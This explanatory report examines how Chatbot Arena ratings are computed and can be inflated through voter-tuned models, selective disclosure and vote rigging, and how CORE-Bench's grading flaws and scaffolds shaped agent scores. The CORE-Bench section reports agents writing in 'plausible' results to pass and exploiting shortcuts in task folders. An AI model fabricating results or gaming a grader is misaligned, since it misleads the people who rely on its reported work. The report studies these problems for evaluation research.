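A different sample of votes would have produced slightly different ratings. Until July 2025, Arena estimated this uncertainty with the bootstrap. It repeatedly drew a new set of votes at random from the real ones, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and fitted the ratings again each time. The spread of these ratings gave the confidence interval. Arena now calculates almost the same interval directly, which is much faster. Chiang and colleagues note that this kind of calculation remains valid in large samples even if real preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. In that case, the interval is for the best-fitting rating, which may still predict some battles badly.

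LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the published code behind the leaderboard, includes an example from July 2025 in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rating of 1,124 (95% interval 1,118 to 1,131) and the next model had 1,098 (1,082 to 1,114). Chiang and colleagues proposed that a model's rank should be one plus the number of models whose whole interval is above its own. By that rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro was first and the next five models shared second place. The November 2026 leaderboard numbers the models in order of rating, so Gemini 4 Neon is third and Muse Wonder fourth, although both have 1,512.

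Confirming a small lead takes many votes. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by seven points. If two nearly equal models were compared only with each other, it would take about 9,500 decisive votes to reduce the margin of error on the gap to seven points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* found that removing very few votes can change which model comes first. The intervals also account only for random sampling error. If the visitors are unlike most users of AI, more votes from the same kind of visitor will narrow the intervals without making the ranking more representative.

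### Who votes, and on what

Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. In their early data, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, with every other language below 2%. They sorted the prompts into 600 topics, the largest of which made up only about 1% of the total. They saw this as a sign of diversity, although the topics were narrow enough that Python games, basic Python and database queries counted as three separate ones.

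By November 2026, Arena (2026) had placed 3.1 million of its 9.2 million text votes, about a third, in its software and IT category. Only 5.5% of prompts qualified as requiring expert-level reasoning when Arena introduced a category for them in November 2025.

The mix of prompts affects the ratings because one model's lead over another can vary widely between subjects. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge in place of voters. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python games but only 53.3% on film recommendations, which correspond to rating leads of almost 600 points and about 23 points. The samples are too small for the exact figures to be reliable, but the difference between the two topics is large.

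### Do voters agree with experts?

Chiang and colleagues also compared the votes with expert judgments. They took 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B and 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts, graduate students at Berkeley, judged the replies without knowing which model wrote them, looking up facts and spending three to five minutes on each battle. Voters agreed with an individual expert 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time.

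The paper describes this as high agreement, but GPT-4 Turbo was much the stronger model in both pairings, so people who usually chose it would often agree by chance. Against Llama 2 13B, voters chose it 81.2% of the time and the first expert 89.4%. If their choices were otherwise unrelated, they would have agreed in about 75% of battles (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106), slightly more than the actual 72.8%. The result was stronger for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the second expert agreed with voters 83.1% of the time, compared with about 71% expected by chance. These estimates ignore ties, which could lower the agreement expected by chance. Still, the study provides much weaker support for individual votes than its headline percentages suggest.

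A ranking can be correct despite many careless votes, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. The voters put GPT-4 Turbo ahead of both rivals, as the experts did, but understated its lead. Its 81.2% win rate against Llama 2 13B among voters corresponds to a lead of about 250 rating points, while the experts' 87% and 89% correspond to roughly 330 and 370. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

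Voters' mistakes don't cancel out if they consistently favour one kind of reply. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. If the Arena's visitors judge the same way, a model could gain points by writing longer and neater replies, even if they were less accurate.

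### Style control

In August 2024, the Arena researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced a correction for this in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added the length and formatting of the replies to the Bradley–Terry calculation. For length, they used *z* = (*L*ₐ − *L*ᵦ)/(*L*ₐ + *L*ᵦ), where *L*ₐ and *L*ᵦ are the lengths of the two replies in tokens. A difference of 20 tokens gives a *z* of 0.02 when the replies are 520 and 500 tokens long, and 0.33 when they are 40 and 20. For formatting, they counted headings, bold text and lists.

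The program fits a coefficient for each of these features along with the models' ratings. Suppose length is worth 150 points for each unit of *z*. A model whose replies were twice as long as an equally strong rival's would then get a 50-point bonus and win 57% of the time. The program attributes those extra wins to length, so they no longer raise the model's rating. After this correction, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of battles only when the two replies have the same style.

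The ranking changed noticeably. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two smaller models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT, and Llama 3.1 405B reached third. Length had by far the largest effect.

Li and colleagues warn that longer replies may also be better. Explaining each step of a proof adds length and helps the reader, so the correction could take away credit a model deserves. Only an experiment that varied length while keeping the content fixed could properly separate the effect of length from that of content. The right correction may also depend on the task. When Arena found in August 2025 that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard, it went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry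 ratings there.

Researchers can add other features in the same way, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues did with emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Arena corrects the votes from converted chats for visitors' tendency to favour the reply on the left and to favour models from the company whose model they were already talking to.

### When preferences have no single order

The formula ranks every model on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C even more often. But real preferences can be circular. For example, three equal groups of visitors might rank the models differently: programmers A, B, C; students B, C, A; and novelists C, A, B. Two thirds of visitors would then prefer A to B, two thirds would prefer B to C, and two thirds would prefer C to A.

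If all three pairs meet equally often, the three models' best-fitting ratings are identical. The formula then predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although each pair's votes actually split two to one. More votes would only narrow the confidence intervals around these misleading ratings.

If A and C never met, the result would be worse, with A rated 120 points above B and B 120 points above C. A's 240-point lead over C implies that A would win 80% of their battles, but A would actually lose two thirds of them. Missing matchups like this are common on the real leaderboard because many older models were retired before the newest ones arrived, so their relative positions depend on chains of battles with models in between.

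*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such circles in the preferences of AI judges. When it compared 20 models with one another, instead of comparing each with a single opponent, the resulting ranking was closer to Chatbot Arena's. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) extends the formula to allow for circular preferences. Separate leaderboards for coding or writing can also help if the circle comes from mixing different kinds of prompt, but not if it comes from people disagreeing about what makes a good poem.

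### What live voting does well

Because its prompts are fresh and it has no answer key to leak, the Arena can rank models released years apart on one scale. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, now ranks 307th, and better models can still score above the current leader.

Voting also works for requests that have no single right answer. Zheng and colleagues started with an MMLU question about what happens when America's central bank buys bonds, then asked two models for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, which was not trained for conversation, mostly repeated that the money supply would increase. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B trained on conversations, explained the effects on loans, prices and jobs. An answer key covering every good reply to the request for examples would be hard to write, but most readers could tell which of these two replies was more useful.

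## Can a model rise in Chatbot Arena without becoming more capable?

Yes, a developer can tune a model to voters' taste without improving its answers, or test many versions in private and publish whichever scores best. Outsiders can also raise a model's rank with fake votes. In the best-known case, Llama 4 Maverick, the version Meta submitted to the Arena was not the version it released.

### Llama 4 Maverick

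Meta launched Maverick in April 2025 as a model that anyone could download. The announcement gave a Chatbot Arena rating of 1,417, enough for second place, but mentioned only in passing that the rating belonged to "an experimental chat version". Within days, the Arena's team said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

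The team published more than 2,000 of the tuned version's battles and added the downloadable version to the Arena. That version ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025). The announced rating was therefore a poor guide to the model people could download.

The lower rank was not a reliable measure of capability either. The Decoder notes that even Qwen 2.5, an older Alibaba model, ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks Maverick 15th of 101 at its release.

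In an example from Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, the tuned version responded to a question about the time with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, and never gave a simple answer. But formatting probably explains only part of its success. The Decoder reports that the tuned version fell only from second to fifth when the Arena applied style control, which corrects for length and formatting. Most of its lead over the released version must have come from something else, such as its tone or replies that people had good reason to prefer.

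### Counting the private tests

Later in April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the most detailed investigation of the Arena so far. Several of them worked at Cohere, a company whose models are ranked there, and others worked at universities and research institutes. They combined records of two million battles with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers.

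The Arena's public data left out private tests, so the team wrote a program that collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025. The program asked the hidden models for their identities and then voted for a tie. The Arena discards votes from battles like these, so this shouldn't have affected the rankings.

The program found 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for prompts with images. Google had ten private models and Amazon seven, while academic laboratories had none. The counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them. For example, some of the Arena's own test systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. *The Leaderboard Illusion* replaces Meta's name with "one provider" in its abstract for the NeurIPS conference later that year.

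Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the policy had been public since March 2024. Both sides are partly right. The rules LMSYS (2024) published let developers test an unreleased model anonymously, see its rating in private and withdraw it, but they didn't mention entering many versions of one model at once.

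LMArena also denies favouring large companies, saying that any developer could submit as many models as the site had room for. It says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had already explained that Cohere had never tested models privately before, and entered several that spring to measure how much the practice helped. An opportunity open to everyone is still unfair if only some developers know about it, and Singh and colleagues learned that other companies were testing multiple versions only when they complained to the Arena in November 2024.

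### How picking the best version inflates a rating

A developer can raise a model's Chatbot Arena rating without improving the model by testing several variants and publishing only the top-rated one, a practice called selective disclosure. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants, and each one's measured rating is its true rating plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The largest of the ten errors averages about 1.5*s*, so the published rating will be about 1.5*s* too high on average.

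Singh and colleagues calculate that *s* is about 347/√*n* rating points after *n* votes against equally strong opponents. With 3,000 votes per variant, *s* is 6.3 points, so the top-rated of ten variants would be overrated by about 10 points, and the top-rated of 27 by about 13. Four times as many votes would halve these errors. For comparison, the top two models were seven points apart in November 2026.

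Retesting the published model using only new votes removes this bias, because a variant that was lucky in the first test is no more likely than any other to be lucky in the second. If the Arena adds the new votes to the old ones, the bias shrinks gradually. An initial excess of 10 points would fall to about 5 after another 3,000 votes and to 1 after another 27,000. In 2025, LMArena listed privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so their scores included the lucky votes.

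Singh and colleagues nearly agree with LMArena about how many points luck can add to a model's score. LMArena estimates about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' formula gives 18 points for 50 identical variants, but it uses an approximation that overestimates the gain. The exact average for normally distributed errors is about 14 points.

The main dispute is over a much larger gain. Singh and colleagues also simulated variants that differed in true strength, and claimed that private testing could add 100 points or more. LMArena fairly objects that they chose the spread between variants arbitrarily and that the result depends on this choice. The May 2025 version of the study still gives a gain of 100 points for ten variants in one place, while the main discussion and technical appendix give 50 points for 20 variants.

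Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the real Arena. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena answers that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But the developer could have exploited that noise through selective disclosure, by publishing the 1,069 and withdrawing the 1,052.

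Two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Even with that gap, their confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the experiment is only weak evidence about how much real differences between variants affect scores.

### When the variants really differ

Developers rarely test identical copies. Suppose the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The highest measured rating will be about 32 points above the variants' average. About 29 of those points reflect voters' real preference for that variant, and the other 3 or so are luck that would disappear with fresh votes.

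Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias and note that it persists no matter how many votes come in. LMArena replies that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. LMArena has the better statistical argument, because the 29 points are not an error in the published model's rating. The gain is unfair only to the extent that rivals got fewer tries.

However, LMArena also says that any substantial gain must come from "substantial model improvements", which assumes that the replies people prefer are better replies. If the ten variants differ mainly in tone and layout, the developer gains 29 points without making the model more capable. The same could happen without private testing if a developer trained one model to suit voters.

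In its first reply, the Arena's team stressed that it published a score only for the model a developer released. Willison found this disappointing because it did not address the practice of quietly dropping the other scores. A model that came first on its only attempt is more impressive than one chosen from 27, but the leaderboard does not show the difference.

### Who gets the battles and the prompts

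Singh and colleagues estimate that 20.4% of all Arena data went to OpenAI and 19.2% to Google. The 83 open-weight models, which people can download under certain restrictions, received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena objects to a figure of 8.8% for open models and says the correct share is 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about the definition of "open", since Singh and colleagues' two groups add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

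Some models also appeared far more often than others. On 28 February 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was in 34 of the 100 battles the program collected. No model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI ever appeared in more than 3.4% of a day's battles. These are each developer's highest daily figures, from small samples, and GPT-4.5 had just come out. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It also favours new models, which need votes quickly.

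Extra battles also give a developer extra data. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt that Arena visitors send to the model. Developers whose models ran elsewhere could request only 20% of the data from their own models' battles. Private variants collect prompts too. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat some of them. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. A developer with plenty of recent prompts can therefore guess what many future prompts will be like.

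### Training on Arena data

To find out how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. GPT-4o compared each reply with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and chose the better of the two. They also tested all three copies on MMLU, the older multiple-choice exam.

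| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. LMArena objects that no people voted in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that training on Arena data would produce the same gain in the Arena. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But a test that ranks ordinary models correctly can still overrate a model trained on data that closely resembles the test.

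Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to the Arena. But MMLU is a poor check for this because, as Zheng and colleagues had found, it largely misses the effects of tuning for conversation. A model that had become a much better assistant might get the same score. A stronger test would have used conversations from outside the Arena, because a gain on those would have shown that the model was better at conversation in general.

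The experiment shows that a model can do much better on Arena-style prompts without getting better at the subjects MMLU tests. It is unclear how much of that improvement would help someone with a different kind of request.

### Models that quietly stopped appearing

The Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing. Those models averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025. LMArena did not dispute this number in its reply and promised to mark retired models clearly.

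The Arena had retired about 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones, counting both official and silent removals. Open models were retired at higher rates, but the difference is much smaller than the total of 205 might suggest. The lack of notice was a problem for every kind of developer.

Retirement can also distort the ratings of the models that remain. Singh and colleagues simulated four models competing on two kinds of task. Model D usually lost to B and C on the first kind but beat them at least 80% of the time on the second. The battles began mostly with the first kind and gradually shifted to the second. When D was retired halfway through, B and C ranked higher than they would have if D had stayed and beaten them.

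The mix of prompts that users submit also changes over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early got little credit for it. The Arena's correction for uneven matching can't make up for Russian battles that the retired model never had.

### Fake votes

Vote manipulation is the clearest way to raise a model's rating without improving it, because the model doesn't change. An attacker first has to work out which hidden model wrote each reply, from the reply's style or by asking the model to identify itself, and can then vote for a favourite regardless of quality.

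*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and universities including Berkeley, estimates that about a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no defences against bots. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that a few hundred could be enough. Both teams used offline copies of the Arena to avoid corrupting the real one. The second team's copy had 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models.

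If a model has won half of its 10,000 votes, just 300 more wins raise its rating by about 10 points, which is about as much as the luck from ten private variants. Waiting for the favoured model to appear is slow, so the most efficient attacks in the second study also used battles between other models. Those battles affect the favoured model's position because the Arena calculates all the ratings together.

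These results show the risk to an undefended site, but neither study shows that anyone has carried out such an attack. The first team worked with the Arena's developers on defences that made attacks considerably more expensive, and the Arena began adding logins and tests to block bots. In September 2025, it also started removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. Singh and colleagues point out that the Arena still tells developers the codenames of their own hidden models and when testing begins, which could help a dishonest developer.

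### Do voters prefer accurate models?

Honest voters can also prefer the worse reply. Surge AI says it reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning reply made up a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Two people choosing at random between two replies would disagree about half the time, so a rate of 52% would make the votes practically worthless. Chiang and colleagues found much higher agreement between voters and experts, which is hard to reconcile with Surge's figure. Surge also has a commercial interest in the idea that amateur judgments are unreliable.

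Arena's own data are better evidence. In July 2026 the company introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. To build it, Arena extracted more than two million checkable claims from models' replies and used AI agents to search the web and estimate the probability that each was true. In each battle, the reply with the higher average probability won a second, factual contest. About 87% of the claims in ordinary text battles were true.

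Models that did well in the votes were only slightly more likely to do well on accuracy, and Arena calls the two "largely orthogonal". Most top models lost points as accuracy counted for more. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily, while OpenAI's models generally rose or stayed level. Arena suggests that a long reply full of facts can win votes by seeming thorough, even though it contains more mistakes.

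A model can avoid false claims by refusing to answer, so accuracy is not the same as capability. Still, the rankings by votes and by accuracy are almost unrelated, which is strong evidence that votes alone can't show which models are reliable on facts. More votes or equal access for every developer would not solve this. The combined ranking gave accuracy a weight of 25% at launch, but visitors had to switch it on themselves.

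### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. Arena has fully adopted one of them, according to its mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy* and a more recent version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy since |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Not adopted: developers see the results privately and can withdraw a variant |
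| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Not adopted: developers may test several, with no stated limit except the site's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | Not adopted: Arena can retire a model for reasons such as age or cheaper, better rivals |
| Choose pairs to reduce uncertainty, without favouring large companies | Partly adopted: public models usually have equal chances, but Arena still makes exceptions |
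| List every retired model | Adopted in June 2025 |

Chatbot Arena now states in its policy that developers may test multiple variants. This addresses the complaint about secrecy but doesn't remove the advantage of having more attempts.

Arena has done more about the statistical bias. Since September 2025, it has labelled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough fresh votes come in after release. This rule is broader than LMArena's original promise, which applied only when a developer tested more than ten models at once. But the original plan required 2,000 fresh votes, while the current policy requires only "enough". Arena also shows the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have, so a small lucky lead looks less decisive.

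Other changes address what happened with Maverick. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer can have a score listed up to two weeks before a model's public release, but must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The same policy lets developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions) for a public model in the Arena. A company could use one to make replies friendlier or more detailed without changing the model.

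Withdrawn scores are still private, so nobody outside Arena and the companies can tell how many variants a developer tried before publishing one. Researchers would have to identify the hidden models again, as Singh and colleagues did in 2025, to find out whether the changes had reduced selective disclosure.

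## What does CORE-Bench measure, and what was learned when agents solved it?

Like Humanity's Last Exam, CORE-Bench has an answer key, but its makers produced the key by running scientists' code. An agent passes a task if it gets the same code to work and finds the same results in the output. The best agent in 2024 passed about a fifth of the hardest tasks, and by December 2025 another had passed nearly all of them. When researchers then read the agents' work, they found problems with more than two thirds of those tasks. Agents still did almost perfectly on a corrected version.

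### Reproducing a result

Computational reproducibility means that other people can get a paper's results by running the original code on the original data. *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, by the benchmark's makers in AI as Normal Technology, describes this as a much smaller job than replication, which means doing the experiments again. Even so, it often fails, since the authors may not have recorded which versions of software libraries they used, and old libraries may not work on new computers. Siegel and colleagues cite a 2022 challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce 28 machine learning papers that came with code and data. They fully succeeded with only 18, and in six cases they failed even after talking to the authors.

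In a typical CORE-Bench task, an agent gets a folder with a paper's code, its data and a README file of basic instructions. The agent has to install the libraries, work out which script to run, run it, and search the output for the answers to between one and eight questions. For example, it may have to report a neural network's accuracy after the tenth round of training, or the correlation between two measurements in a plot of kitchen air quality. Every task has at least one question whose answer the agent can't realistically guess, so it can't pass by guessing alone.

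CORE-Bench's answer key contains the output of the code rather than the numbers in the published paper, so if a paper has a misprint, the agent gets credit for reporting what the code produces.

### How 5,090 code packages became 90 papers

Testing whether a paper is reproducible can take hours, so Siegel and colleagues looked for papers that were likely to be. They used CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish their code, data and a working software environment together as a "capsule". Of the site's 5,090 capsules, 1,657 were in Python or R and came from the three fields the team had chosen. Of the final 90 papers, 37 are from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine.

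Each capsule had to meet ten criteria:

| Requirement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a publicly accessible paper | Unpublished and private research |
| Comes from computer science, medicine or social science | Physics, engineering and other fields |
| Uses Python or R | Stata, MATLAB and other languages |
| Has a README | Code with no instructions |
| Runs in under 45 minutes | Long simulations and most training of large models |
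| Needs only a fairly simple command | Analyses with many manual steps |
| Labels its results clearly | Disorganised output |
| Gives similar results each time | Results that depend heavily on chance |
| Takes up less than 10 GB | Large datasets |
| Works when the team runs it on its own machines | Papers that nobody can reproduce |

Some of these criteria were necessary for scoring. One rejected capsule produced a probability estimate of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second, so no single answer would have been fair. Other criteria made the tasks easier than ordinary scientific work. Siegel and colleagues say they wanted a high score to be achievable.

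The last criterion, which excludes irreproducible papers, has the largest effect on what a score means. Siegel and colleagues saw no need to include them because they were testing whether agents could run code, not whether papers were correct. A score of 95% therefore doesn't mean that an agent could reproduce 95% of published research. It also can't show whether the agent would notice that a result was impossible to reproduce.

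### Three levels of difficulty

The team set aside 45 papers for developing agents and 45 for testing them. It turned each paper into three tasks with the same questions but different amounts of help, for a total of 270 tasks. The scores below are for the best agent in 2024, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Level | What the agent gets | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | 60.0% |
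| Medium | A Dockerfile, which rebuilds the software environment automatically, and instructions for using it | 57.8% |
| Hard | The README, code and data | 21.5% |

Because the questions are the same, the differences between levels show where the agent went wrong. Its score fell by only about two points when it had to run the code in a ready-made environment, and by another 36 when it also had to build the environment. Agents often kept trying to install the same library until they reached the spending limit of $4 per task. Raising the limit to $10 increased GPT-4o's score on the development papers only from 26% to 31%.

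The agent was also inconsistent. In three attempts at each of the 45 hard test tasks, it solved 14 tasks at least once but only four every time.

### Why correct answers failed

Some code gives slightly different results each time it runs, for example because it starts from random numbers. To allow for this, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of a further run 95% of the time. For *n* runs with mean *x̄* and standard deviation *s*, the interval is

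*x̄* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

With three runs, *t* is 4.303 (from a standard statistical table) and the square root is 1.155, so the interval extends 4.97 standard deviations either side of the mean. If the three runs gave accuracies of 80%, 81% and 82%, the mean would be 81% and the standard deviation one percentage point, so any answer from about 76% to 86% would pass.

The interval is this wide because three runs give a poor estimate of how much a result normally varies. If the team had known the true standard deviation, the interval would have needed to extend only about 2.3 standard deviations either side of the mean (1.96 × 1.155). A range of ten points could accept an answer of 77% from an agent that had used the wrong setting. But only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that varied between runs, and the team had already excluded capsules with highly variable results.

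The opposite problem, intervals that were too narrow, was more serious. When all three runs gave the same number, the standard deviation and the width of the interval were both zero, so only an exact match could pass. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the code produces the value 0.4929241 but the plot's legend rounds it to 0.493. An agent could take either number from a correct run, but only one would pass. The same calculation can also give different last decimal places on different computers.

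Three runs can also miss variation completely. For one question, all three manual runs gave the same answer, but several agents later failed the question without making any visible mistake. The team ran the code twice more and found that the answer could vary. If the code gives an unusual answer one time in five, three runs will all give the usual one about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

### From 21% to 95%

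The agent that scored 21% was CORE-Agent, which Siegel and colleagues made in a few days by adapting AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent. They added hints about common mistakes and a check that the report was in the right format. With the same language model, unmodified AutoGPT scored 6.7%. The researchers expected stronger models to need less of this kind of help.

Members of the same team later included CORE-Bench in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests many models with the same scaffolds to compare them fairly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports that a new version of CORE-Agent beat a general-purpose scaffold in nine of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench. By autumn 2025 the highest score was 51%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

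Its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored only 42% with CORE-Agent, which made it look like a step backwards. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini tried it with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, and it scored 78%. The leaderboard team spent three days checking his results. Its announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, from December 2025, compares four Claude models:

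| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5's better result, with Claude Code, also cost less: $87, compared with $153 and $169 for the two CORE-Agent runs that scored 42%, according to the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*. The team suggested two explanations for the better result. Anthropic may have trained the newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed hints may have helped weak models but hindered stronger ones. Either would undermine the idea that a scaffold can be neutral between models.

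Carlini had also noticed that the program was marking correct answers wrong. The team found eight tasks with this problem. Some had zero-width intervals, and others had questions with more than one reasonable reading. The team removed a ninth task because its code needed a dataset whose web address no longer worked. These corrections raised the score from 78% to 95% and left two tasks unsolved.

Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% without any change to the model. Changing the scaffold added 36 points, and correcting the grading added 17. The leaderboard gives a manually corrected score only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, so comparing that 95% with the uncorrected 51% for Opus 4.1 exaggerates the difference.

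The 95% figure soon became evidence for a broader forecast about AI research. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gives a 60% or higher chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* lists CORE-Bench among the benchmarks he relies on. The benchmark is relevant because researchers constantly build on other people's code, and Siegel and colleagues call reproduction a necessary step towards agents that do new research. But CORE-Bench gives the agent the code, the data and the question. Even a perfect score would not show that an agent could choose an experiment worth running, so most of the support for Clark's forecast must come from other evidence.

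### Problems in 31 of the 45 tasks

Nadgir and colleagues, several of whom helped build CORE-Bench, later examined all 45 hard test tasks. They used a language model to search the agents' logs for suspicious steps, then checked by hand everything it flagged and every task the agents failed.

They found errors in 15 tasks. Seven had grading that was too strict, four were impossible to solve, three had unclear or faulty questions, and one had a wrong answer in the key. That task asked for the highest value on a plot's vertical axis, but the key gave the lowest.

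They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts that let an agent answer without reproducing anything. In one, the agent was supposed to run an analysis and report how many counter-arguments of a certain type it found, but it could get the same number by counting the rows marked "TRUE" in a file already in the folder. In another, it had to name the blue line in a plot, and could guess the name from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours.

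Four tasks had both kinds of problem, so 31 of the 45 tasks were affected in total. Because the errors lowered scores and the shortcuts raised them, nobody could tell from the original 95% how much of the work the agents had done.

These problems were hard to find in 2024 because most agents never got far enough to reveal them. An agent that can't install a library never produces the correct answer that the grading would wrongly reject. Kapoor and colleagues had already found some agents writing in "plausible" results to pass, but a thorough check became much easier once agents were completing most tasks.

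The team removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added ten to create CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 with CORE-Agent solved all of them, and several other agents missed only one. Scores should have fallen if the agents had depended on the shortcuts that the revision removed, so these results are good evidence that the best agents could do the work. However, an agent can still pass by running only the part of the code it needs, without reproducing the whole paper.

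### The same model at 51% and 95%

Tests on the corrected version showed that the scaffold affects more than Claude's scores. At the same reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with CORE-Agent but 94.9% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own programming tool. It had up to five hours per task with CORE-Agent and only 45 minutes with Codex CLI, so a shortage of time doesn't explain the lower score.

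| Model | CORE-Agent | Its developer's own tool | OpenCode, an open-source tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |

CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6, so scores from a single scaffold would not give a fair ranking of the models. The reasoning settings also differ slightly across the table. Scaffolds also matter on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games.

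The logs from one task show how this happens. GPT-5.4 had to run a program that sorts data into categories and report a measure of its accuracy. With CORE-Agent, the links to the data were broken and the input folder was empty. The model searched the web for the paper instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from a different experiment. With Codex CLI, the program crashed because the path to the working folder was too long for one of the program's components. GPT-5.4 found the cause, changed one setting and got the right answer.

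Agents that found the cause of an error and fixed it were right 95% of the time, while those that gave up on the original code and wrote their own were right 68% of the time. The difference was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, which suggests that it wasn't just a result of agents using targeted fixes on easier tasks. With Codex CLI, agents chose the targeted fix 82% of the time, compared with 49% with CORE-Agent. Models using CORE-Agent also read answers off images of plots much more often, even when the exact number was available as text.

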